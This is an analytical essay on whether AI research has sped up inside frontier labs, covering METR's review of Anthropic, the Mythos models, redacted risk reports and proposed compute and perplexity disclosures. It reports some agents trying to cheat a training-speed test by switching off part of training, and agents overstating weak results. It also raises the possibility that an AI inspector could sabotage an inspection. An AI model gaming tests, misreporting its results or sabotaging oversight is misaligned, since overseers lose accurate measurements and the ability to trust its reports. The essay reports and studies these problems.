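On real data, the method placed a break in April 2024, when the yearly rise went from 0.35 to 0.69 on the original scale. Epoch AI later found a speed-up in three of four measures: the index, METR's time horizon (the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model completes half the time) and a combined score for mathematics. It found none in the fourth, WeirdML, which gives models unfamiliar machine-learning problems, five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

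Developers have put much less effort into that kind of test. The three measures that sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. So at least part of the acceleration probably comes from what developers chose to train for. WeirdML also has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change.

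Test scores also lag behind research. METR points out that faster research shows up in scores only after a developer has built the results into a model. The public then has to wait for the model's release.

### People, agents or more experiments

Even an exact figure for the software gain would not show who or what produced it. *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff* makes the general point that faster algorithmic progress could come from more research labour or from more compute for experiments, and the two have grown together.

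In Greenblatt's formula, labour has an exponent of 0.55 and research compute 0.45. Software progress therefore doubles if research compute grows 4.7x while labour stays the same, or if labour grows 3.5x while compute stays the same. The extra labour could be people or agents, and the published scores might look identical in each case.

Mythos Preview is the clearest example. In April 2026, Anthropic described the model's tests in a system card, the document a developer publishes alongside a new model. Anthropic used its own version of the Epoch index, the AECI, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. The scores of Anthropic's best models had risen along a fairly straight line until Mythos Preview, which scored above the line.

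Anthropic compared the slope before and after three possible breakpoints, one for each of the three models before Mythos. Progress sped up by 1.86x to 4.3x, depending on the breakpoint. The range is wide because a line that starts at the model just before Mythos has only two points. Those two models came out about two months apart, so releasing Mythos two months later would have halved the slope. Mythos's score was also uncertain because few of the benchmarks were hard enough for it.

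Anthropic uses the index mainly to rule out acceleration caused by AI. It argues that if overall progress has not accelerated, AI cannot have accelerated it. This argument works only if the other causes of progress are steady. AI could speed up research in the same months that growth in compute slowed, and the index would keep rising at the same rate.

For Mythos the line did bend, and Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled its pace of progress:

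- **Interviews:** the people responsible for the advances said that the AI models of the time had given them no significant help.
- **Timing:** any AI contribution to building Mythos came from earlier models, so the bend shows nothing about what Mythos itself can do.
- **Productivity:** staff estimated that Mythos made them about four times as productive as having no AI at all, which Anthropic thought would speed up overall progress less than twofold.
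- **Follow-up:** early claims that Mythos had made major discoveries on its own shrank when Anthropic looked into them.

Only the interviews bear directly on what caused the jump. The other three concern whether Mythos would accelerate later research, which is the question Anthropic assesses under its safety policy. Anthropic calls the interviews its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it can least support in public, because the details would reveal its research. It gave external reviewers more information, but everyone else has to rely on the company's account.

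The productivity figure is also hard to interpret. Anthropic believes that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times as much uplift, or about 40x. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, that implies an exponent of about 0.19, and a 4x uplift would speed up progress by only 30%. With Greenblatt's exponent, the same 4x would make software progress 2.1 times as fast. Some of the gap arises because software is only part of overall progress, but the two figures still imply very different estimates of how much researchers matter.

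Outsiders proposed a more ordinary cause for the jump, a larger training run. Todd could not rule this out, and Greenblatt thought bigger or better pre-training explained a substantial part of the jump. This is compatible with Anthropic's account, since people can discover a better method and then use it in a bigger run. To estimate how much each contributed, someone would need to know the compute of each run and the results of Anthropic's experiments with the old and new methods. Anthropic placed its next release, Claude Opus 4.7, back on the old trend in its system card, but the model came out nine days after Mythos, far too soon for any help from Mythos to show.

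### Testing AI systems as researchers

Outsiders can test whether AI systems can do research, instead of working backwards from scores. Most such tests ask an agent to improve a single number, like the speed of a program, so that a computer can grade the result. Some of these tests have become too easy. In one of Anthropic's own, a model has to speed up the training of a small language model. A fourfold speed-up counts as four to eight hours of human work, and Mythos averaged a 52-fold speed-up.

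METR designed a harder test based on the NanoGPT speedrun, where volunteers had already found most of the easy improvements. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The budget includes wages, the agent's inference and the compute for experiments. The agent achieves more than the human on budgets below the horizon and less on budgets above it.

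METR carried out six runs, starting its agents from a March 2026 record with a training time of about 86 seconds. According to The Decoder, each run could spend up to $10,000. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR estimates that a 1% improvement costs $2,500 in human labour, so $10,000 of human labour would have made training about 4% faster. The horizons ranged from zero to about $3,300, compared with some $250,000 of human effort on the project so far.

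The speedrun's maintainer thought about 70% of the better models' changes were good enough to include. He admired one low-level optimisation by GPT-5.5 but described most of the others as adjustments to settings. Some agents also tried to cheat, for example by switching off part of the training just before the finish.

The gap between 52x and 1.5% probably reflects the starting points more than the models. An agent can make huge gains on code that nobody has optimised, while a leading developer's code has had years of expert attention. METR's experiment may also underestimate the agents. Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost in most runs, and METR thinks its set-up was inefficient, though it doubts that a cheaper one would have raised the largest speed-up. Prime Intellect, a company that ran a large automated search on the speedrun, reports that its agents beat its human baseline.

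Many research questions have no single number to improve, so some developers have sent AI-written papers to academic reviewers who didn't know who or what had written them. In 2025, one of three papers by the system AI Scientist-v2 passed the acceptance threshold for a workshop. But reviewers disagree a great deal. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers, each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the successes.

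Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried a different approach, which they call shadow evaluation. They took the main questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS and gave each question to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent could not look up the answers, because they were not yet online. It had six days, $3,000 of inference, GPU credits for experiments and access to the web. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

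The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed sensible directions, close to those the human authors took, but dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets and presented these weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up on their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course, although more than half of the inference budget was left at the end.

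The agents also asked other AI systems to review their drafts. These reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the problems that the human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures, so the first agent's software was probably not the main cause.

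Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had done the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Two members of the team, Kapoor and Narayanan, acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) that they are known for a particular position on self-improving AI, and they recruited collaborators who disagreed with them. Still, the scores were so low and the reviewers so confident that bias is unlikely to have turned two good papers into rejections.

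Mythos did better on an easier kind of problem. Before its release, an outside group that Anthropic does not name gave it an unpublished machine-learning task that takes five key insights to solve. Mythos found four, while Claude Opus 4.6 had found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find those four. But the task was well defined and gave quick feedback, unlike the questions in the shadow evaluations. Mythos also showed some of the same weaknesses, including poor judgement about the quality of its ideas.

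### From a test result to a company's pace

Kapoor and Narayanan think agents can speed up narrow work, such as making existing systems more efficient, but doubt that this will lead to explosive progress. The steps that people still did at the old speed would limit the overall gain. This is a good argument against explosive progress, but even a doubling of the pace would be a large acceleration, and outsiders could easily miss it.

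If a public model does well on a test, its developer can do at least as well, since it has the same model and probably better tools. A poor result doesn't rule out better performance inside the company, which may be using a stronger model that it has not released. Outside tests also take months to prepare. By the time METR's results and the shadow evaluations appeared in the summer of 2026, Anthropic had already released more capable models than Opus 4.8.

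Both tests also measured agents working alone. Inside a company, a researcher can choose the question, stop a bad line of work after an hour and give the agent only the parts it does well. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. An agent that fails half its short tasks might fail every six-day project but can still save a lot of time if someone checks the results. METR considers a controlled comparison of researchers with and without AI the ideal way to measure this, but one is difficult to organise.

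Public evidence could become more informative if the supply of chips stopped growing. *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff* argues that if progress kept accelerating anyway, a significant part of it would have to come from labour rather than compute. Outsiders could observe this without access to any company's records, but they would still not know how much of the labour was human.

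## What company data and an outside review at Anthropic showed

Until the autumn of 2026, outsiders could only infer the pace of AI research inside companies from the models they released. Then Anthropic let METR study its internal records for eleven weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) is the closest thing so far to a direct test of whether AI research has sped up inside a leading company. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably the main reason.

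### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, so the review took about half a year of one person's work. METR accepted no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

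The reviewers saw most of what outside estimates lack. METR's own list, which thezvi reprints, includes:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models;
- the history of algorithmic efficiency in pre-training and reinforcement learning;
- figures on training compute;
- headcount, and which staff were responsible for which advances;
- surveys of how much AI sped up each team;
- the amount of code people wrote and the amount the company spent on agents;
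- internal documents about research that AI had done on its own.

METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and the interviews avoided some topics. METR relied heavily on two Anthropic researchers, who collected data, did some of the analysis and commented on the work. METR believes these two know more than anyone else at the company about measuring acceleration, but they work for the company under review. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, as ETV Bharat notes. It isn't clear which way this would bias its staff, since fast progress may please investors but worry regulators.

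METR had reasons to expect a different result. Its reviewers write, in a text reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that a marked acceleration would be surprising because improvements get harder to find and past progress depended on growing compute. Some other input would therefore have to increase enormously to double the pace.

### A steeper line

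The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's overall judgement is less precise than this interval. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3, partly because the answer depends on the analyst's choice of method. Bot Mutiny reports that other methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Rodriguez, in *AI is now building AI twice as fast*, a podcast episode from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says nearly all the versions gave a figure of around two, so the low figures seem to be exceptions.

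The 1.9x estimate includes the three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given an estimate of 1.7x without the newest models. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either figure.

The released models' scores alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos on an otherwise steady trend. But the scores of the newer, unreleased models keep rising faster than the earlier trend, which a single jump would not produce.

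A one-off jump could still explain part of the rise. Rodriguez reports an objection from the philosopher Toby Ord, who points out that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings such a jump. After allowing for this, Ord estimates an acceleration of only about 1.4x.

A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Anthropic had put the old trend at about 13.6 AECI points a year and Mythos Preview at 5.8 points above it. A year at 1.9 times the old pace would bring about 26 points. If the 5.8 points were a one-off gain from size, they would account for nearly half of the extra progress, and the remaining 20 or so points would be 1.5 times the old pace. But if part of Mythos's lead came from better methods, that part counts as software progress and Ord's correction is too large.

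The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that METR's conclusion doesn't rest mainly on the test scores, which are just the part Anthropic let it publish. METR says the unpublished evidence made it take the twofold figure more seriously. That is a fair answer to the claim that METR overlooked something, but other people can't check that evidence. Someone who trusts only the published scores could reasonably choose a figure closer to Ord's.

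METR's own analysis also produced 1.4x when it included models from all developers instead of comparing Anthropic only with its own past. One possible explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were unusually low, so some of its recent growth was catching up with rivals. Another is that rivals tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to test this, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but was convinced by it.

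### Why METR thinks AI was the main cause

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic was using more compute, but capability rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, so compute that grows by the same factor each year adds the same number of points each year. Capability growth speeds up only if compute starts to grow by a larger factor or something else improves faster.

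If the contribution of compute stayed the same, software must have sped up by more than the headline figure. Suppose that software supplied half of the earlier progress, as Forethought assumes, and that the overall pace is now g times what it was. The speed-up in software is then

(g − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 2g − 1

If overall progress were twice as fast, software progress would be three times as fast. At METR's low figure of 1.3x for overall progress, software would be improving 1.6 times as fast as before, and at its high figure of 3x, five times as fast. These numbers depend on the even split between compute and software, but software would speed up more than overall progress under any split that gave compute a share.

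METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, if the pace has doubled, it would have risen to only 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR calls the 80% estimate very uncertain, and Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it from the public text.

Progress seems to have sped up in October 2025, which Rodriguez says is about when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. But METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, so the timing is weak evidence that AI helped start the acceleration. The better argument is that the acceleration lasted. Rodriguez lists a hiring spree, a new source of data and a research breakthrough as possible triggers, but says they can't explain why it continued. METR's case is therefore stronger for the summer of 2026 than for the months when progress first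 sped up.

Staff told METR that AI helps mainly as an assistant and makes few contributions entirely on its own. One researcher described finding promising directions because people can "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". This still changes how research works, because a person who can test ten ideas with little effort doesn't have to guess in advance which one is best. METR saw some signs that AI would soon contribute more by itself. This is consistent with Anthropic's own figures, in which Claude led about a quarter of research work in August.

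METR's published finding concerns training compute, but experiments also use compute. Tadepalli may now accept that the acceleration is real, but in his essay he attributes much of it to research compute, as the title states. Whether the acceleration counts as software-only depends on where the extra research compute came from. If Anthropic bought or rented chips faster than before, outsiders could in principle have seen the purchases. If it moved chips from other work to experiments, its total compute would have stayed the same.

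### Twelvefold productivity and twofold progress

Anthropic's staff gave much larger estimates when METR asked about their own work. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model said that AI made them about 12 times as productive, on average. The Indian Express reports that this was double the figure staff had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. Infobae gives two reasons: people answered with little effort, and one person's improvement is not the same as a company's. If AI makes coding 12 times as fast but a project still needs a week-long training run, the project takes at least a week. Many people can therefore feel far more productive without the company moving much faster.

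It is also unclear what the staff meant by "productive". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict test for Anthropic's earlier claim of a fourfold gain. The claim passes only if the company would be just as happy with no AI and staff who did everything four times as fast, including thinking and meetings. Redwood Research considered this very unlikely. A twelvefold gain would be even harder to believe on the same test.

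A broader survey suggests that the wording of the question matters. In the survey, which METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent said AI made them 3x as fast but changed the value of their work by only 1.4x to 2x. METR expects speed to overstate value, presumably because people also use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. The same respondents put the change in value at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and predicted 2.5x for March 2027.

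Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR applied several standard economic models to this figure and found that coding agents alone would have more than doubled a researcher's effective output (Kwa 2026). He assumes that a line of code is as useful and as compact as it was before 2025, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

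A simple formula shows how eight times as much code could mean much less than eight times as much research. If output is proportional to

(code)^(1/3) × (other work)^(2/3)

and the amount of other work doesn't change, 8x code doubles output. This is an illustration and not one of Kwa's models. A larger exponent for code would give a larger gain.

The 12x and the 2x may be compatible. The table below converts the staff's estimates into a pace of overall progress, using the two exponents from earlier, the 0.19 implied by Anthropic's view and Greenblatt's 0.55. Greenblatt's exponent applies only to software progress, so his column again assumes that software supplied half of all progress.

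| Self-reported productivity | Model that staff were using | Overall pace, Anthropic's exponent | Overall pace, Greenblatt's exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | Mythos Preview | 1.3x | 1.6x |
| about 6x | Mythos 5 | 1.4x | 1.8x |
| about 12x | Best internal model, October 2026 | 1.6x | 2.5x |

METR's central guesses imply that AI raised the pace from about 1.2 times the old rate to 2 times, a factor of 1.7. That factor falls between the two columns for both Mythos 5 and the October model. The staff could be roughly right about their own work even if the company moves only twice as fast. However, the exponents are too uncertain for this comparison to confirm the staff's estimates.

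The two figures also cover different periods. The polls describe work in October, while the AECI trend covers a year in which staff mostly used weaker models. A tool that staff started using in the autumn can't have helped build a model that finished training in July. If the twelvefold figure reflects a real change, that change should show up in the models Anthropic trains next.

### The August risk report

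Anthropic has set an early-warning threshold, which Rodriguez describes as the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, the company plans to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development and to have made its models harder to steal. The exact size of the acceleration therefore determines when those protections should be in place.

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below twofold. A confidential version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate was just under two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote in the confidential version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

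METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97x. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public version's "less than two". This criticism is fair, because no measurement of research progress is precise enough to separate 1.97 from 2. The public wording was consistent with the estimate, but it suggested a margin that Anthropic could not have known it had.

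In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It disagrees about the threshold, which it thinks those models may plausibly have crossed already. METR (2026) had also reviewed the previous risk report, from February, and expected Anthropic to revise its public text in line with the changes anticipated in METR's updated review.

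A doubled pace doesn't necessarily mean Anthropic has crossed the threshold, at least as Rodriguez words it. If AI supplies 80% of a twofold acceleration, AI alone takes progress to about 1.8 times the old rate. But METR's range is wide enough that the true value could be on either side of the threshold. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, took her colleagues' findings to show that Anthropic had already crossed it. Anthropic apparently came to agree, as Rodriguez reports that the company said so in its latest filing for the share sale, based on the current pace and what it expected from its next models.

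### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could say that information had been removed and whether the findings depended on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published its main conclusions freely, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

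Publishing all the evidence might not have settled the matter, because much of the unpublished material has several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic are unsure how to fit it together. Even so, METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

The missing evidence is especially important for predicting what happens next. METR saw no sign that a shortage of compute, data or algorithmic ideas would seriously hold up progress over the following 12 months. It considered compute for experiments as well as for training, so its view is relevant to the dispute over whether experiments will limit automated research. But the reviewers changed their minds about the bottlenecks several times as they received more detailed information, and they are not confident in their final view. Anthropic removed the analysis behind that view,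 so other researchers can't see what changed the reviewers' minds or judge whether they are likely to change them again.

Anthropic's Sam McCandlish defended the redactions on the day METR published. According to ETV Bharat, he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details behind the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. He thought Anthropic had made the right choice but said the company was still weighing the decision.

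This argument is hard to dismiss, because the evidence that best explains an acceleration is also the evidence competitors would most like to have. Publishing that a particular training method had improved efficiency tenfold, for example, would show outsiders where the progress came from, but it would show rivals too. Still, the argument justifies secrecy towards rivals better than secrecy towards everyone. thezvi would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary to get a report at all. He also supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could let legislators examine the evidence without publishing it.

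### Checkable tasks and real research

METR limits its twofold estimate to "well-specified tasks", where a computer or a language model can grade the answer. The AECI consists mostly of such tasks, and developers can train for them directly. Progress on messier work could be slower, and the index would then overstate how much more useful the models had become.

METR also gives reasons the estimate could be too low. Some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and AECI growth has at times understated the growth in real-world effects. For example, Rodriguez reports METR's observation that scores on mathematics tests have not started rising much faster, even though AI systems have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Scores can't rise much further on a test that models have nearly mastered.

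OpenAI has published figures closer to everyday research. It estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. This doubling does not mean that the research went twice as fast.

Suppose people have to do every task that an agent fails, and a success costs them no time. Out of 100 tasks, they would have done 77 in March and 54 in October. They could then get through the same work

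77 ÷ 54 ≈ 1.4

times as fast as in March. Checking the agents' work takes time, which would make the gain smaller. Tasks that people would never have attempted without agents could make it larger. The calculation also leaves out longer projects, where an early mistake can spoil days of work.

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues that progress on real research tasks has been slower than benchmark scores suggest. His argument fits METR's warning about checkable tasks. It also fits the shadow evaluations, in which agents handled the engineering but gave up too easily on their research ideas. OpenAI's success rates are evidence against a strong version of his argument, because they rose substantially in seven months on work that resembles research. But those tasks are short, and OpenAI produced the estimates itself.

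METR studied only Anthropic, so nobody outside OpenAI has tested OpenAI's figures in the same way. OpenAI counted how often its agents finish a task, whereas METR asked how fast an entire company's models were improving. An agent that succeeds twice as often may speed up a company a little or a lot, depending on how much of the company's work consists of such tasks.

### What the companies had already disclosed

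thezvi points out that METR's findings are consistent with what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. Anthropic had published its figures on code in June, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which appeared about six weeks before METR's report, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x, and the Haiku 5.5 card raised this to 1.7x. A careful reader of these documents could have put the acceleration well inside METR's range before the report came out.

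The company's public statements turned out to be roughly right, which is a serious objection to the claim that software-only acceleration leaves nothing for outsiders to see. An outsider who believed them would have been closer to METR's estimate than one who dismissed them as marketing.

But many well-informed people did not draw that conclusion. Greenblatt, who follows the subject closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x for 2026. Rodriguez reports that Greenblatt now says he was seriously wrong and that METR's report changed his view a lot. According to thezvi, METR's team did not expect a substantial acceleration either. Both Greenblatt and the team had access to the public statements, but readers had no good way to decide how much to trust them.

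In April, Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled its pace of progress. In August it wrote that AI was speeding up research by less than a factor of two, and by November it reportedly considered its threshold crossed. The pace may have changed over those months, or Anthropic may have reassessed the same evidence, and someone who read only the published statements could not tell which.

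METR's review made the claim of acceleration more credible, because a group with no stake in Anthropic's sales had ruled out faster growth in training compute. But outsiders learned of the acceleration because Anthropic chose to publish its estimates and invite METR to review its data. None of this evidence came from counting chips or measuring power, and a company that wanted to hide a similar acceleration could have withheld all of it.

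McCandlish also promised another report within weeks. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* describes it as Anthropic's own analysis of how fast its AI is progressing. ETV Bharat adds that the report is meant to state where the company stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety policy that contains its thresholds.

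## Disclosures and inspections that could make software progress measurable

METR could judge Anthropic's pace because it saw records that AI companies normally keep private, although Anthropic removed most of that evidence from the published findings. Outsiders could learn a lot from far less information. The most useful single figure would probably be how much compute a company's newest methods need to match a result it achieved a year ago.

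### Compute needed for a fixed result

This is one of 14 metrics that Chan and colleagues propose for tracking automated AI research. Suppose a company's 2025 methods needed 10^25 FLOP to train a model that scores 60% on some test. If its 2026 methods reach 60% with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, its software has improved by

10^25 ÷ (3.3 × 10^24) ≈ 3x

If its 2027 methods need only 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, that year's gain is 9x, or twice the earlier pace. Chan and colleagues would report the gain as a percentage cut in compute, but a factor is easier to interpret, because the percentage in this example rises only from 67% to 89% when the pace doubles.

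Outsiders attempt a similar division with public models, but the company knows both numbers. It can also train models with the old and new methods side by side. A run of 10^23 FLOP, about as much compute as the Chinchilla experiments used, would cost about $210,000 at $3 per chip-hour. Chan and colleagues suggest that a company could save money by measuring only post-training, or by making rough estimates from past runs.

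A fixed target gets easier to reach every year, so the figure can mislead. In the example, the methods of 2027 need only a 27th of the original compute, and a test at that scale reveals little about methods that help only in the largest runs. The compute needed to score 50% could also fall each year while no method gets past 75%. The company should therefore measure several levels of performance and add harder ones over time.

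The result also depends on what the company counts, such as whether it includes the compute used for a distilled model's teacher. Chan and colleagues want companies to report both training and inference efficiency, which would show when savings in one kind of compute came from using more of the other. Researchers also need to tune the old methods as thoroughly as the new one, or they will overstate the gain.

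### OpenAI's text-prediction scores

OpenAI published a different measure in November 2026. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported how well the company's models predict text after pre-training, from GPT-3.5 onwards. The test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code that the models have not trained on, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The score is

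log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

where N is the number of tokens in the text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. Lower scores are better. The last column of the table converts the scores into the geometric mean probability of the correct token, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token |
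|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further major new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

These scores miss most of what happens in post-training. The perplexity test measures only how well a model predicts the next token of an existing text, so the ability to reason doesn't improve the score. OpenAI lists this among the measure's weaknesses. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer cuts its pre-training tenfold and makes up for it with better post-training. Its new model would get a worse score despite being equally capable.

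In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores although they came out almost three years apart. Someone who watched only perplexity would have concluded that OpenAI made little progress in the years when it developed reasoning models.

The perplexity scores improved steeply in 2026. OpenAI attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and in smaller part to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. Perplexity alone doesn't measure software progress, because a larger training run also lowers it. It would if OpenAI also published how much compute its new methods need to match an old score.

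Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose one tokeniser splits 1,000 bytes of code into 250 tokens and another into 200. A model that scores 0.80 with the first and a model that scores 1.00 with the second have predicted the code equally well, since 250 × 0.80 = 200 × 1.00 = 200. Dividing by the length of the text removes the difference:

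200 ÷ (1,000 × ln 2) ≈ 0.29 bits per byte

Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested this unit when he reported a score of 0.819 for Microsoft's new model, MAI-2 Base. His figure is directly comparable with OpenAI's because Microsoft uses the same tokeniser and had access to the same test text. Other companies don't have that access, and if OpenAI published the text, models might train on it. An independent body could perhaps hold a private test for everyone.

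Nobody knows the lowest possible score either, because some of the text is unpredictable. A model that goes from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38% of the removable error if that lowest score is 0.60, but only 13% if it is 0.30.

Pachocki nevertheless wants developers to use perplexity, along with other measurements, to pace their work. They would agree on a limit and not go past it until they could understand and monitor their models well enough, for example with a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. A company that reached a limit on perplexity alone could get around it by shifting its effort to post-training.

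### Records of how research is done

Neither measure shows whether people or agents did the research. The table lists records that would help fill this and other gaps in what outsiders know.

| What outsiders can't tell | What would help | Access needed | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether inference serves research or customers | Compute divided by use | Job and agent logs | Companies define the categories differently |
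| Whether agents are replacing human labour | Researchers' time; compute's share of spending | Activity records; accounts | Time isn't output; chip prices change |
| Who had the important ideas | Credit for each advance | Interviews with staff | Memories and motives differ |
| Whether a run uses a new method | Review of the training code | Code | Reviewers may not recognise the method's value |
| What unreleased models can do | Tests before release | The models | Models may recognise a test |

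A breakdown of compute by use is the most direct way to detect automated research in a company's inference. Chan and colleagues propose separating pre-training, later training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and inference for customers. If internal inference grew much faster than inference for customers, agents would probably be doing more of the research. Companies already track their compute closely but rarely publish this breakdown, because it would show rivals their resources and how productively they use them.

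A simpler figure is compute's share of research spending. If a company spends $6 billion on research compute and $2 billion on other research costs, the share is 75%. If compute spending rises to $10 billion and the other costs stay the same, the share is 83%. The increase could mean that agents are taking over researchers' work, but a larger training run or more expensive chips would also raise the share.

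Chan and colleagues also propose software that records how researchers spend their time. If researchers wrote less code and spent more time directing agents and checking their output, that would be stronger evidence of automation than a benchmark score. Headcount is harder to interpret. As agents improve, companies may employ fewer researchers, or they may hire more because people become more valuable while some essential tasks still need them.

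Companies could also publish lists of what their agents may do without human approval, such as launching a training run or changing production code. These lists are fairly easy to compile, but they can understate the agents' freedom because staff may approve requests without really checking them.

All these metrics can miss large speedups near full automation. If agents do 90% of a project almost instantly and people do the rest at the old speed, the project goes 10 times as fast as before. If agents then take over half of the remaining work, it goes 20 times as fast, although the automated share has risen by only five percentage points. Chan and colleagues warn that automating the last bottleneck could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics.

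Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) describes OpenAI's published account of who had the key ideas for two models. Pre-training researchers credited people with all the central ideas for GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, and one said Codex had identified key insights. Post-training and safety researchers credited people with every idea they named for either model. If OpenAI published such an account for each new model, outsiders could follow how AI agents' role changed, though they would depend on staff to remember accurately and on OpenAI to report fairly.

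OpenAI also asked research staff what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. In Greenblatt's formula, losing 30% of compute slows software progress to 0.7^0.45 ≈ 0.85 of its former pace, and losing 40% of labour slows it to 0.6^0.55 ≈ 0.75. If the agents are worth exactly that much, they make software progress about 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. This conversion is very rough, and the question was hypothetical. But asking about trade-offs is probably more informative than asking people how productive they feel, and it gives a much smaller number.

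OpenAI warns that its agents may succeed more often partly because researchers have changed which tasks they delegate. Giving each new model the same set of tasks would remove that problem. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that longer working hours for agents do not imply more research, since OpenAI has not shown that output grows in proportion to the hours.

### Inspecting the research itself

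Inspectors could examine the work directly instead of relying on the company's figures. Scher lists 28 mechanisms for verifying an international agreement to restrict frontier AI research. Inspectors could use several of them at companies whose existence and data centres are already known.

One option is to have an AI system review all of a company's research code, experiment logs and documents. It could report that some code contains a new training algorithm without showing the code to the human inspectors. The inspectors would still have to confirm that the system saw everything and that nobody could trick it. The system might also try to sabotage the inspection.

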